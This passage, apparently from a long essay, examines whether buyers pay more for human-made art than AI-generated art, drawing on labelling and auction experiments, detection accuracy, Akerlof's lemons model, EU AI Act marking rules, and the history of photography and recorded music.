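Scarcity also seems to help other AI-designed goods. Kim, Shin and Shin (2026), in *Enhancing the authenticity of AI-designed souvenirs*, found that offering such souvenirs for a limited time reduced the harm that AI design did to their appeal. They measured what people said they intended to buy, which may differ from what people actually buy.

### What labels do to ratings

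Researchers can test whether people care who made a picture by showing the same picture under different labels, so that differences in quality can't explain the results. Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar ran six experiments of this kind, with 2,965 participants in all. In the earliest, 119 people rated 28 pictures on a seven-point scale. The researchers randomly labelled half the pictures as human-made and half as AI-made. The AI label lowered the average score by 0.18 points. It also lowered ratings of how skilful the pictures seemed by 0.30 points and how expensive they seemed by 0.45 points.

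Columbia Business School, where the three researchers worked, highlights a bigger number in its summary of the experiments. In one experiment, people valued a painting 62% lower when it was labeled as AI-made. They named a price but had no chance to buy the painting.

People put a lower price on AI-labelled paintings even when they had nothing to compare them with. In one experiment where each person saw only one kind of label, the AI label made pictures seem less skilful and less expensive, but made no clear difference to how colourful or complex they seemed. The summary's further claim, that people thought more highly of human-made art only when they saw it beside AI art, is therefore not true of prices, though it is true of one finding about creativity. A human-labelled painting seemed more creative when people had just seen an AI-labelled painting than when they had just seen another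 human-labelled one.

The effect of comparison gives some support to step 5, the claim that abundant pictures raise demand for works that models can't make. If seeing AI art makes people think more highly of human art, artists could benefit from the spread of AI art. However, the finding is about ratings, and people who rate a work more highly won't necessarily buy it.

A label can also change how a picture makes people feel. *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) describes five experiments by White and Rebecca Ponce de Leon with more than 1,500 participants. At two art museums in an American city, the researchers showed visitors paintings of people who were suffering, such as miners and disaster survivors. An AI model had generated all the paintings, but the researchers told half the visitors that an artist called Jamie Kendricks had made them. Visitors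 who believed that AI had made the paintings felt less empathy for the people in them. The effect was the same when the researchers said that paintings by real artists were AI-made.

In later experiments, people also felt less awe when they thought AI had made a work, and the researchers concluded that this explained the loss of empathy. They then set up a stand in an office building lobby, showed passers-by a painting of disaster survivors, and invited them to donate some of their participation payment to charity. People who thought the painting was AI-generated were less likely to donate. The label therefore affected what people did with real money, though they were giving to charity and not buying the picture. All of the museum paintings showed hardship, and a sincere human maker probably matters more for that subject than for a picture of a lighthouse in a hotel.

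The preference researchers find also depends on how they ask about it. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, had 250 people rate works on a scale and 102 others choose between two works at a time. The choices showed a preference for human art that the ratings did not. The researchers argue that comparing works is closer to how people encounter art in real life. Comparison is a more sensitive test, but it doesn't measure how strong a preference is or how much more people would pay. Everyone might choose the human picture even if they would pay only a penny more for it, which would barely raise the artist's earnings.

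People form beliefs about who made a picture even when it has no label. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which Scott Alexander showed readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked them to judge which were human-made and to name a favourite. Readers were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. They may have liked it more because they thought a person had made it, or the influence may have run the other way. Even among those who thought worst of AI art, 47% had chosen an AI picture as their favourite. People who prefer human art may therefore pay for a generated picture without noticing.

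### What labels do to bids

Rating a work costs nothing, so some researchers ask people to spend real money instead. Shoppers often hide how much they want something to get a lower price, so these studies need rules that reward honesty. In one common method, researchers ask a participant for the most she would pay and then draw a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys at that price. Otherwise she keeps her money. Naming a smaller figure can't lower the price, but it might make her miss a purchase she would have been glad to make.

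Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, used this method with 654 Americans. Participants read a biography of the author Jason Brown, then the beginning of a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4, a language model, had written the story in Brown's style. The researchers told half the readers that GPT-4 wrote it and let the others believe that Brown had. They then interrupted the story, and readers could offer part of a 50-cent bonus or a few minutes of typing work to read the ending.

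Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings were spread). But both groups offered about 18 cents for the ending, with a difference of only a fifth of a cent, and their typing times differed by about two seconds. Afterwards, 37% of all participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but made no clear difference to their offers.

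Opinions may still affect spending. Across all readers, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. At that rate, the AI label should have lowered offers by only 1.3 cents. The margin of error is roughly two cents either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop that small. Readers halfway through a story may also want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, so the label might matter more to somebody deciding which book to start.

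*No Silver Lining* (Lane, 2025) reports the closest test for pictures. Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker auctioned human-made and AI-generated artworks and found no favouritism towards human work in the bids. Demand for AI art did depend on people's attitudes to AI, so Lane suggests that human workers may do better in places where more people dislike AI.

These auctions could have missed a premium of 50 pence for human-made work. Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, planned for four groups of 60 people. Given how much bids varied, groups of that size would reliably reveal only a difference of about £1.20 or more, which is a lot for a small artwork.

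The same three researchers and Timo Heinrich have since run a larger version, reported in *A Silver Lining?* (Lane, Pickard and colleagues, 2026). Their registered plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), called for 1,068 people from across the United Kingdom, enough to detect a difference of about 58 pence. Each person has £12 to spend and bids in ten auctions, either for small prints or for mugs with haiku on them. Some learn that humans made the pictures or poems, and others that AI did. The highest bidder in each group of four wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so it again makes sense to bid what the item is worth to you. One of the ten auctions, drawn at random, is carried out with real money.

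To make the comparison fair, the researchers use only pictures and poems whose origin people can't guess, and they match human and AI items by what other people say they would pay for them. They predicted that the AI label would lower bids for both prints and mugs. Hamburg University of Technology's announcement of the finished paper in July 2026 doesn't give the results.

The largest experiment with known results used computer games. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,025 Americans for three studies of a small market. Some designed simple games by instructing an AI program that wrote the code, and an AI working alone designed other games. Players then said how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play one of these games instead of a very basic version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for games designed by AI alone and 37 cents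 for games designed by people.

Across the studies, players offered an average of 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for games designed by people when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. That difference of less than a cent could easily be chance. Players had noticed the labels, since they remembered them correctly 93% of the time. Telling players that the payment would go to the human designer also made no difference.

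However, the label on the "human" games told players that the designer had worked with an AI, so they were choosing between a person directing an AI and an AI working alone. Somebody who values hand-drawn work might see little difference between the two. The result matters more for an illustrator who generates her pictures with AI and hopes to charge extra for her ideas. If picture buyers are like these players, they won't pay that premium.

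The bids in Imas and Mandel's study seem to conflict with these results, but exclusivity may explain the difference. In the plan for the 2026 auctions, 252 people bid in groups of four on the same ten human-made pictures, and each group has one winner. That makes 63 winners, or about six per picture. Buyers might care little about who made a picture unless they will be its only owner. To test this, researchers could repeat the auctions and tell half the bidders that they were bidding for the only copy.

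### Why ratings and bids can differ

Ratings let people express an opinion for free. Somebody who thinks AI companies have treated artists badly can give a generated picture two points out of seven. But when she bids for a print, she also has to think about whether she has a wall for it and what else she could do with the money.

Hypothetical prices have a different weakness, because people may answer by guessing what is fair or usual. Horton and colleagues found that an AI label also lowered people's estimates of how long a painting took to make, by 77%. The 62% drop in price may partly reflect a belief that something made quickly should be cheap. People can believe that and still like the painting just as much, and they may be willing to pay more than they think is fair.

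Even a sincere difference in ratings may have little effect on spending. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, asked 117 people to rate answers written by four AI models and bid for access to the models. They consistently preferred some styles of writing, but Karim found no significant relationship between how attractive they found the writing and how much they bid. People may take pleasant writing for granted and pay for something else, such as usefulness. Buyers of stock pictures may likewise prefer a human photographer, but not enough to pay extra.

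Bids can also understate people's preference for human-made work. Abel and Johnson point out that their readers made their offers in private, whereas people may buy human-made work partly to show others what they believe in. For example, visitors may ask who made the painting in the living room, and the owner may enjoy telling them it was a woman in the next village. Bids in an anonymous online auction don't capture the value of that enjoyment.

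Real bids are the best evidence of what people will pay in the situation the researchers set up, but they don't measure everything people care about. The museum visitors who felt less for the miners got less out of the paintings, and that would be a loss even if they would have paid just as much for a print. Music listeners seem to react similarly. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes a study in which people enjoyed and even preferred AI songs, but changed their preferences when they learned where the songs came from.

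### From cheap prints to expensive originals

The print auctions leave out most of what makes art expensive. In the 2026 plan, the human-made pictures come from art students, a university library and a German museum. The researchers reject any picture that is signed or that they recognise as a famous work. The winner gets a small print that the artist never touched, and she doesn't know the artist's name. The auctions are therefore a good test of whether people pay extra for human-made commodity art (step 2), but not of whether they pay for a particular painter's canvas (step 4).

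The auctions also compare averages, while an artist may need only a few keen buyers. Suppose 5% of people would pay £8 extra for a print because a person made it, and everybody else is indifferent. The average bid would rise by only 40 pence, less than even the larger auctions could reliably detect. In a city of a million people, though, 5% is 50,000 customers. The £12 limit also hides the strongest preferences, because somebody who would pay £200 for a hand-drawn picture can't bid more.

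Other evidence suggests that some buyers care who made a work. Members of the Chinese commission community who stake money on livestreamed drawing contests clearly do, and the new customers of the printmaker in Jiang and colleagues' survey may too. But there may be too few such buyers to support all the illustrators who now compete with image models.

Many buyers of expensive originals, unlike buyers of prints, expect to sell them again. A collector who doesn't care whether a person made a painting may still pay extra for human work if she thinks the next buyer will care. Collectors could also pay extra for AI art if they came to expect it to sell well. In November 2024 a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da sold at auction for $1.08 million, according to Columbia Business School. This shows that a work can be expensive without a person having painted it, but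 like the sale of Cattelan's banana, it was a single sale of a heavily publicised novelty, so it is weak evidence of what other robots' paintings would fetch.

Audiences would probably pay less to watch a robot dance than a person, but neither the print auctions nor the games market included live performance. Researchers could auction real tickets to two versions of the same show, one with a human dancer and one with a robot, and compare the bids.

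Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to the kind of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, and are less sure about markets with superstars, such as music and books. They also think buyers who get to know a designer might develop a preference that a one-line label doesn't create. A local portrait painter's customers have met and talked to her, whereas buyers in the study read only that "another participant" had designed a game.

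### Might the preference fade?

People who grow up with image models may not mind them. Petrova raises this possibility when discussing the loss of awe, and PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* leaves open whether the bias against AI writing will fade as it becomes common.

The bias against AI-labelled work shows little sign of fading so far. Horton and colleagues ran their first experiments in 2017 and 2018, before most people had heard of image models, and their last in 2023. AI labels made pictures seem less valuable throughout, although the experiments differed too much to show whether the effect was growing or shrinking. Abel and Johnson found that the label had much the same effect on readers who knew a lot about AI as on those who knew little. If familiarity quickly removed the bias, the better-informed readers should have shown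 less of it. But these results don't show how people who grow up with generated pictures will respond.

The bias against AI art could grow. A researcher writing in Scientific American describes three experiments, each with 100 people, and concludes that moral resistance to AI art is something people "learn over time". On this view, a person has no strong feelings about the first generated landscape she sees but objects later, perhaps after hearing how companies trained the model.

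How long people go on preferring human work therefore depends largely on why they prefer it. Among the readers in Abel and Johnson's study who said they would pay more for human writing, 81% said it was more meaningful, 64% cared about writers' livelihoods, and about a third had ethical or environmental objections to AI. Worries about livelihoods could grow if more artists lose work, or ease if AI companies start paying artists. The feeling that human work means more may last longer, since it doesn't depend on how companies behave.

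The wish to own what others can't have is probably the most durable of these motives. Imas expects it to grow as people get richer, because it depends on comparison and so is hard to satisfy. But it may not always favour human artists. Buyers learned to accept numbered photographs as scarce, and they might come to see numbered AI prints the same way. Repeating Imas and Mandel's auctions every few years would show whether the 21% that exclusivity adds to an AI print was rising towards the 44% it adds to a human one. If it was, human artists would be losing an advantage that improvements in image quality had not taken from them.

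## Can buyers tell which works a person made?

Someone who prefers human-made pictures will pay extra for one only if she believes a person made it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how this kind of doubt can drive good products out of a market. In his example, sellers of used cars know which ones are unreliable "lemons" and buyers don't, so buyers won't pay the price of a good car for any of them.

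### How doubt lowers prices

Suppose buyers value a human-made picture at £100 and a generated one at £20. Half of the pictures on offer are human-made, and each of those costs its artist £70 to make. If buyers could tell the two kinds apart, artists would sell at £100 and earn £30 a picture. If they can't, the average picture is worth only £60 to them:

0.5 × £100 + 0.5 × £20 = £60

Artists would lose £10 on every sale at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers then realise that only generated pictures remain, and the price falls to £20. Some buyers would still pay £100 for a human-made picture, and artists would accept it, but an honest artist can't convince buyers that she made her picture herself.

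If a share h of the pictures is human-made, buyers offer 20 + 80h pounds. Artists cover their costs only when h is at least 62.5%, so a market can survive a few fakes. But because generated pictures cost almost nothing to make, dishonest sellers can list a great many. If nine pictures in ten are generated, buyers offer only £28.

The £80 gap in this example is much larger than most auction experiments suggest. If buyers would pay only £2 extra for human work, their doubt about whether a person made a picture can't cost the artist more than £2.

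### Telling by looking

Buyers who can sometimes spot a generated picture will pay more for pictures that look human-made. Suppose they judge both human-made and generated pictures correctly 75% of the time. Three quarters of an artist's pictures then look human-made and sell for £80 each, while the rest look generated and sell for £40. Her average price is £70, just enough to keep her in business.

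People who look at art usually do worse than that. In an online test Scott Alexander ran in late 2024, 11,123 people judged 60.6% of the pictures correctly, according to Chen and colleagues. They thought a person had made 63% of the human-made pictures and 42% of the AI-generated ones. Buyers with that much skill would raise the artist's average price only from £60 to about £62. Self-described art experts got 66.9% right. Alexander had left out AI pictures with obvious flaws, which made the test harder, but a dishonest seller would leave them out too.

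Participants tended to credit their favourite pictures to people, which made generated favourites especially hard for them to spot. They took these for human work 68% of the time, compared with 46% for other participants looking at the same pictures. Those with the lowest opinion of AI art mistook their generated favourites for human work 80% of the time, although they were slightly more accurate than others overall.

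Training in art may not help people much in telling AI paintings from human ones. Huang, Shen and Gan showed 356 people six historical paintings, each beside an AI version, and asked which was which (*Judging AI-generated paintings*, 2026). Participants were right 54.9% of the time. Those with professional training scored 52.6%, not clearly better than guessing, while those with some training scored 58.4%. Two thirds of participants took the real *American Gothic* for the AI picture, possibly because Grant Wood painted it with smooth contours and stiff poses. Six pairs are too few to show how hard it is to identify AI paintings in general, but buyers rarely have the advantage of seeing both versions side by side.

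Realistic photographs seem easier to judge. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) found that people were right about three quarters of the time, though accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found an average accuracy of 85.2% for face portraits from models available in July 2025, though older people scored lower. At 85.2% accuracy, the artist in the example would average about £80 and stay in business. But *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) tested 165 people on deliberately difficult images and found that they were right only 54% of the time. Difficult images matter most because sellers choose which images to offer.

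Software can do better than people. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the best AI model scored 92.8%, against 88.5% for adults in their twenties. Another model, Claude Fable 5, identified every generated portrait but averaged 91.9% across real and generated portraits, which implies that it wrongly flagged about one real photograph in six. Honest photographers could lose sales because of a detector like that, and dishonest sellers could run their pictures through it and list only the ones that pass.

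### A Monet that people took for AI

In 2026 an anonymous artist known as SHL0MS cropped the signature out of a picture of a real Monet water lily painting and posted it on X, according to AInauten News' *What Makes AI Art Worth Collecting?* (2026), a summary of an article in IEEE Spectrum. SHL0MS said that the picture was AI-generated and asked people to explain why it was worse than a real Monet. King (2026), in *Age of opportunism or radical futurism?*, reports more than 600 responses, with complaints about unnatural reflections, missing impasto (thickly applied paint) and a loss of soul.

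SHL0MS had told these people that the picture was AI-generated, and they believed it, so the episode didn't test whether they could detect AI images. It is closer to the experiments in which a false label lowers people's ratings, but less informative, because nobody showed the same picture to a second group without the AI claim. People who recognised the painting may also have said nothing. *How SHL0MS Turned a Monet Water Lilies Painting Into Viral Performance Art* (Meier, 2026) includes SHL0MS's account of steering people who replied towards detailed criticism of the picture. SHL0MS also pointed out that a reverse image search would have identified the painting immediately. A buyer may therefore learn more by checking where a picture came from than by studying its brushwork.

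SHL0MS then sold the picture as an NFT called *Inferior Image*. King gives the price as just over $42,000, while AInauten News reports just over $40,000 after 28 bids. The summary places the reveal before the sale, so the buyer apparently knew the picture was a Monet. The buyer paid for a token connected to a famous prank by a particular artist, so the sale fits step 4 of the argument better than it fits a story about a deceived collector. But it shows only what one bidder would pay for that token, not what an ordinary generated picture would sell for.

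### De Cooman's warning

In *EU rules of origin, signalling and the potential erosion*, the legal scholar De Cooman (2025) applies Akerlof's model to the whole art market. In his version, a lemon is a work with the wrong origin, however beautiful it is. He points to *Salvator Mundi*, which sold for about $60 in the 1950s as a student's copy and for $450.3 million in 2017 as a Leonardo. He argues that sellers of generated pictures have a similar reason to lie, because buyers can't see the difference and would pay less if they knew the pictures were generated.

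De Cooman's evidence that generated art is worth less includes five auctions. The first, of *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy* in 2018, brought $432,000 against a high estimate of $10,000. The next three works sold for close to their estimates, and the fifth didn't sell. He admits that five auctions can't establish a trend. They may show only that the novelty wore off, since he has no matching prices for human-made works.

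De Cooman is also inconsistent about how much damage to expect. He concludes that human artists will leave the market, but writes earlier that a collapse is unlikely. The earlier view is more plausible. Art buyers have faced forgeries for centuries and kept buying, partly because experts authenticate works. De Cooman expects a new kind of expert to check whether a person or a machine made a picture, and thinks this will raise the value of human-made art. In the example, though, perfect authentication would only return the price to £100, its level without the fakes. This would support the argument's weak conclusion, that human work keeps its price, but not the strong one.

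### What each kind of proof can show

Honest sellers can try to prove their claims with what economists call a signal, a costly action that works only if it costs dishonest sellers more than honest ones. In the example, an artist who is believed earns £30 a picture, so she can't afford a signal that costs more than that. Someone who passes off a generated picture as human work gets £100 instead of £20, so faking the signal must cost him more than £80. A written promise fails this test because anyone can make one. A warranty works for used cars because a bad car breaks down, but as De Cooman notes, the owner of a picture may never find out who made it.

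| Proof | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark (a hidden mark added by an image model) | That a model generated the picture | Some models add no mark, so a picture without one may still be generated |
| Content credentials (a signed record attached to a file) | Which device or program created the file, and how it was edited | A camera can truthfully record that it photographed a generated picture |
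| Certification mark | That an organisation accepted the artist's claim | The organisation may check very little |
| Recorded process | That the artist painted this picture by hand | She may have copied a generated design |
| Meeting the artist | That a particular person does this kind of work, or made this picture if the buyer watched | It takes too long for cheap pictures |

De Cooman favours a time-lapse video of the artist at work. A painter can make one easily, and somebody who can't paint would struggle to fake it, at least until video generators can produce a convincing one. The goldsmith Israel Rouchomowsky used similar evidence after the Louvre bought a supposedly ancient gold tiara in 1896. He said he had made it, but the museum's expert didn't believe him until he produced studio photographs and recreated details of the tiara without looking at it. Film of a novelist typing would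 prove much less, since she could be copying from another screen.

A watermark identifies only generated pictures, so it can't directly show that an honest artist made her own work. If every image model added a watermark that nobody could remove, buyers could infer that an unmarked picture was not generated. But people can run some models on their own computers, as they did with the stolen NovelAI model, and can choose one that adds no watermark.

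### What the law requires

The European Union now requires marks of this kind. The transparency duties in Article 50 of its AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026 (Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, 2026). Companies that provide image generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as generated. Systems already on the market had a grace period that ended on 2 December (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, finalised in June (Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me?*).

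These rules will give shoppers only limited help. Software can read the compulsory mark, but someone looking at a framed print can't see it. People who use image generators must visibly label deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people, places or events), but a generated dragon would not normally count as one. The marking rules also give an illustrator no way to prove that she drew her own dragon.

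Platforms can demand more, as the stock library does by making sellers label AI images. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) compares compulsory labelling, backed by penalties, with relying on the platform's own detection. In its mathematical model, compulsory labelling works better only when AI content is valuable but not dominant, and the savings from using AI are large but not overwhelming. When AI work is poor, labels mainly discourage people from using AI without improving what the platform offers. When it is very good, enforcement is costly and labels make buyers distrust good work.

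### Works that are partly generated

A yes-or-no label also needs a rule for mixed work. An illustrator might sketch a harbour, have a model colour it, and repaint the boats herself. Jason Allen, who won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture made with the image generator Midjourney, said he had generated about 900 versions. De Cooman argues in *The Economic Consequences of Generative AI on the Art Market* that a simple label would put Allen's picture in the same class as one made from a one-sentence prompt. The AI Act exempts standard editing and changes that don't "substantially alter" what the user supplied, but doesn't say how much alteration is substantial.

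De Cooman borrows a test from customs law. Under EU law, a product made in several countries comes from the one where it last underwent substantial processing. The EU's highest court has described processing as substantial if it gives the product properties and a composition it didn't have before. De Cooman would therefore call a picture human-made only if the person's contribution was substantial compared with the machine's. Choosing the best of twenty generated pictures probably wouldn't qualify.

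Customs officers can also measure how much value each stage added, and De Cooman suggests doing the same for art. This could become circular. If an AI-generated picture of a harbour sells for £20 and an illustrator's repainted version sells for £100 with a "human-made" label, the illustrator seems to have added £80. But some of that £80 may come from the label, and that part can't count as evidence that the picture deserves the label.

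Describing what the artist did would avoid some of these problems, though buyers would still have to trust the description. If a work is described as "drawn by hand, coloured with AI", a buyer who admires drawing skill can see that a person drew it, and one who wants every mark to be human can see that it doesn't qualify. De Cooman also proposes recording each human contribution, which could help artists claim copyright.

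### Where doubt does the most damage

Checking who made a picture is worthwhile only if the buyer stands to lose more than the time and money it takes. Someone who would pay only £2 extra for a print drawn by a person won't spend an hour investigating the seller. The problem is worst for digital pictures, because they are cheap, the seller is often a stranger, and the file may contain no trace of how it was made. An unknown digital illustrator could therefore lose the premium for human-made work even if many buyers would pay it.

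The problem is smaller for paintings with good records. When a painting sells for $5,000, it is worth asking for photographs of the work in progress or visiting the studio. If a reliable catalogue shows that a painting existed in 1990, no current image model can have designed it. The date of a new painting can't rule this out, since a painter can copy a generated design onto canvas by hand. The buyer then gets a handmade painting but may wrongly believe that the painter came up with the design.

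The audience at a dance performance can see that a person is dancing. The steps or the music may be AI-generated, which would matter to people who came for the choreography but not much to those who came to watch the dancer.

Artists who can easily prove their claims therefore have an advantage when buyers are in doubt, though buyers wouldn't necessarily value their work most. An illustrator whose clients saw her portfolio in 2015 can show that she had her skills before image models existed. A student who starts selling equally good drawings today has no such record, and may have to accept the price of a generated picture until enough buyers have watched her draw.

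## What happened to painting after photography, and to concerts after recording?

People have used image models widely for only about four years, too short a time to show how artists and audiences will adjust. Photography and sound recording have a much longer history. The best-known account of how they affected older arts is *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, a 1935 essay by the German critic Walter Benjamin.

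### What Benjamin predicted

Benjamin thought that an original work has an aura, which he defined as "the unique phenomenon of a distance, however close it may be". A visitor can stand a foot away from an old altarpiece and still feel that it belongs to another time and place. That feeling depends on authenticity, by which he meant the object's history since it was made, including damage, repairs and changes of owner. A postcard with the same image doesn't have that history.

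Benjamin also distinguished cult value from exhibition value. The earliest art served magic and religion, and had cult value whether or not anyone saw it. Priests kept some statues of gods in rooms that only they could enter, and some churches covered their Madonnas for most of the year. Exhibition value depends on people seeing the work. Benjamin argued that copying had made exhibition value dominant, because photographs can be shown anywhere. He called portraits of absent or dead relatives the last refuge of cult value in photography.

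Benjamin predicted that copying would make the aura wither. As a Marxist, he partly welcomed this because he hoped art would serve revolutionary politics once it was free of ritual.

On his blog emptysqua.re, A. Jesse Jiryu Davis argues that copying has made originals more valuable, the opposite of what he takes Benjamin's essay to have forecast. The *Mona Lisa* is one of the most copied pictures in the world, and Davis says more people go to see it every year. He thinks they go because they have seen the copies, and they then make more with their phones. In arts with no unique object, such as novels and films, he thinks the aura Benjamin saw in originals has moved to the creator, which is why people revere Emily Dickinson and Bob Dylan. He expects AI to make human art more precious in the same way, even if machines become just as creative as people.

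Benjamin didn't predict that originals would get cheaper, however. He wrote that copying an original depreciates "the quality of its presence", by which he meant its hold over a viewer rather than its price. Two of his footnotes suggest why prices might rise. In one, he says that mechanical copying helped people distinguish grades of authenticity, and that making these distinctions was an important function of the art trade. In the other, he says that a collector always keeps "some traces of the fetishist" and shares in a work's ritual power by owning it. The same footnote describes the shift that Davis thinks Benjamin missed, in which people come to value the uniqueness of the artist instead of the sacredness of the object.

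Benjamin's claim was about what originals mean to people, so high prices and long queues don't refute it. The *Mona Lisa* is also a poor test of what copying does to art in general, because photographers have copied almost everything in the Louvre and most of its paintings draw no crowd.

### What the camera did to portrait painters

Louis Daguerre's photographic process, the daguerreotype, became public in 1839. Until then, people who wanted a portrait small enough to carry usually bought a miniature, often a watercolour on ivory. The photographer and critic Gisèle Freund gives figures for Marseille in a text reprinted in The Charnel-House's *the golden age of bourgeois portraiture before the rise of photography* (2015). By 1850 the city had only four or five miniaturists. Two of them were well enough known to paint fifty portraits a year and earned just enough from them to support their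 families. Within a few years, Marseille had nearly fifty photographers, who each sold about 1,200 pictures a year at 15 gold francs apiece.

Freund says a photograph cost a tenth as much as a painted portrait. If five miniaturists had each painted fifty portraits a year at 150 francs, their customers would have spent 37,500 francs. The photographers' customers spent about 900,000 francs, 24 times as much, on 240 times as many portraits. That implies a price elasticity of about 2.4. The true figure was probably lower, because this comparison leaves out oil painters and anyone already taking photographs in Marseille in 1850. Photographs were also quicker and more exact than miniatures, so people might have bought more portraits even at the old price.

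Photographers soon faced cheap competition themselves. A large photographic portrait usually cost 50 to 100 francs, the historian Helmut Gernsheim writes in *Creative Photography*, until the Paris photographer A. E. Disdéri found a way to take eight small ones on a single glass plate. He sold a dozen prints the size of a visiting card for 20 francs, or less than 2 francs each. By Gernsheim's account, the format became a craze in 1859 after Napoleon III halted his troops outside the studio and went in to pose. A few photographers disliked mass production so much that they retired, but most had to copy Disdéri.

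In London, miniature painting collapsed within about twenty years. The Royal Academy's exhibition in the first year of Queen Victoria's reign included more than 200 miniatures by some thirty artists, according to Quennell (1982), in *The English Miniature*. Gernsheim reports that the 1859 exhibition had none. In 1865 the director of the London museum now called the V&A wrote that the art had "suddenly collapsed before the cheap mechanical processes of photography". Gernsheim also quotes a judgement that ordinary portrait painting was at one of its lowest points in the mid-1850s, though this may refer to its quality as well as the number of commissions.

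Photography was not the only cause of the decline in miniature painting, at least in France. A tracing machine called the physiognotrace had been taking customers from miniaturists since 1786. Its operator followed the sitter's profile through an eyepiece while a linked pen drew the outline, which an engraver could transfer to metal. These portraits cost as little as three francs. Freund also thinks that the middle classes lost interest in the miniature, an aristocratic form, as they became more secure. In Marseille, therefore, photography may have ended a trade that was already failing.

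Some of the displaced painters found work in photography. Lester writes in *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting* that many miniaturists had to make a living by tinting black-and-white photographs. Gernsheim mentions former painters who became photographers because it paid better than painting. Neither gives numbers, so it isn't clear how many painters managed the change or what they earned afterwards.

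The hand-painted miniature eventually came back. A new society of miniature painters began in 1896, and its annual exhibition now includes around 700 works. When Lester wrote, a portrait by a leading member could cost nearly £2,000. Anyone can get a likeness for free, so these customers must want something else, probably the handwork. This supports the argument's claim that people will keep paying for what a machine can't supply. But the revival came 37 years after miniatures disappeared from the Royal Academy, too late for most of the artists who had lost their living.

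### Did photography free painting?

Imas argues in *Someday we will all be artists* that before photography arrived in 1839, people judged painters largely by how faithfully they could reproduce the visible world. A camera could do that in minutes, so painters turned to things it couldn't do. Monet painted haystacks at dawn and at dusk to catch the feeling of a passing moment, and later movements such as Cubism moved much further from appearances. Imas acknowledges that many portrait painters lost their livelihoods, but thinks that painting as a whole flourished. He expects AI to push artists in the same way towards the parts of their work that machines can't do.

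Writers often illustrate this story with doubtful quotations. The French painter Paul Delaroche supposedly said, on seeing his first daguerreotype, "From today, painting is dead." Imas notes that the quotation is disputed, and the Barnes Foundation's *From Today, Painting Is Dead* (2019) says the story sounds far-fetched. The earliest known source for the quotation is a book Gaston Tissandier published in 1874, eighteen years after Delaroche's death. Photo Museum Ireland's *From today, painting is dead* adds that Delaroche kept painting until he died. Imas also quotes Edvard Munch as saying that he did not fear photography as long as nobody could use it in heaven and hell, but gives no source.

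The dates don't fit the story well either. Imas names the Pre-Raphaelites as painters who had mastered realism before the camera arrived, but they formed their group in 1848, nine years after Daguerre's process became public. For decades the camera seems to have encouraged painters to imitate it. Gernsheim complains that, until the First World War, artists and critics judged paintings by how much detail they showed. He says most painted portraits of eminent people of the period were enlarged, coloured copies of photographs. The Impressionists didn't hold their first exhibition until 1874, in a studio that the photographer Nadar had lent them.

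Painters had other reasons to change. Paint in tubes made it easier to work outdoors, Japanese prints suggested new ways to compose a picture, and private dealers could sell work that the official exhibitions rejected. J. M. W. Turner was already painting buildings that dissolved into light and smoke in the mid-1830s. Rich sitters kept paying painters such as John Singer Sargent for recognisable likenesses into the twentieth century. Photography probably gave ambitious painters one more reason to try something else by making accurate depiction less impressive, but it is much harder to show that Impressionism would not have happened without photography.

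### What a camera could not copy

A reader who replied to Imas's essay objected that photography automated only representation, whereas AI automates "the entire middle layer of creation", including drafting, style and technical fluency. The reader argued that when anyone can work at a high level, skill no longer shows who deserves attention, and that more people will make art but fewer will win lasting recognition as artists.

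If this is right, artists can't escape image models the way Imas thinks painters escaped the camera. Monet's customers couldn't get an Impressionist picture from a photographer, but an illustrator who invents a new style today may find people generating pictures in it within days, as they did with Studio Ghibli's. Her new style then protects her income only if buyers want pictures by the person who invented it. Imas believes they do, because he thinks the artist's story is part of what people buy, but buyers' interest in the author was weak or absent in most of the experiments with real bids.

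Imas's main example of an artist who uses AI as a tool is Chema Mendez, a Spanish collage artist who has worked with it for years. But the work Imas describes in detail, *Relief*, consists of old drawings, paintings and scientific illustrations in the public domain. Mendez made it to mark a study in the journal *Nature*, which has a strong policy against fully AI-generated images. *Relief* is therefore better evidence that some clients insist on human work than that AI helps artists do something new.

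Cameras and image models also differ in who operates them. Few people in the 1850s could take their own portraits, so a city that had supported five miniaturists could support fifty photographers. But the magazine editor who needs a picture for her mortgage article can make it herself with an image model. The Kodak camera of 1888 may be a closer parallel, because it let customers take their own snapshots.

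### Recorded music replaces the cinema orchestra

Recording took work away from live musicians long before the concert boom of recent decades. In the 1920s, cinemas employed pianists, organists and sometimes orchestras to accompany silent films. Sound films made them unnecessary. According to the American Federation of Musicians, a union, about 22,000 theatre jobs disappeared within three years of the release of *The Jazz Singer* in 1927, while soundtracks created only a few hundred. Some of these musicians would have lost their jobs in the Depression anyway, but cinemas did not bring the orchestras back when it ended.

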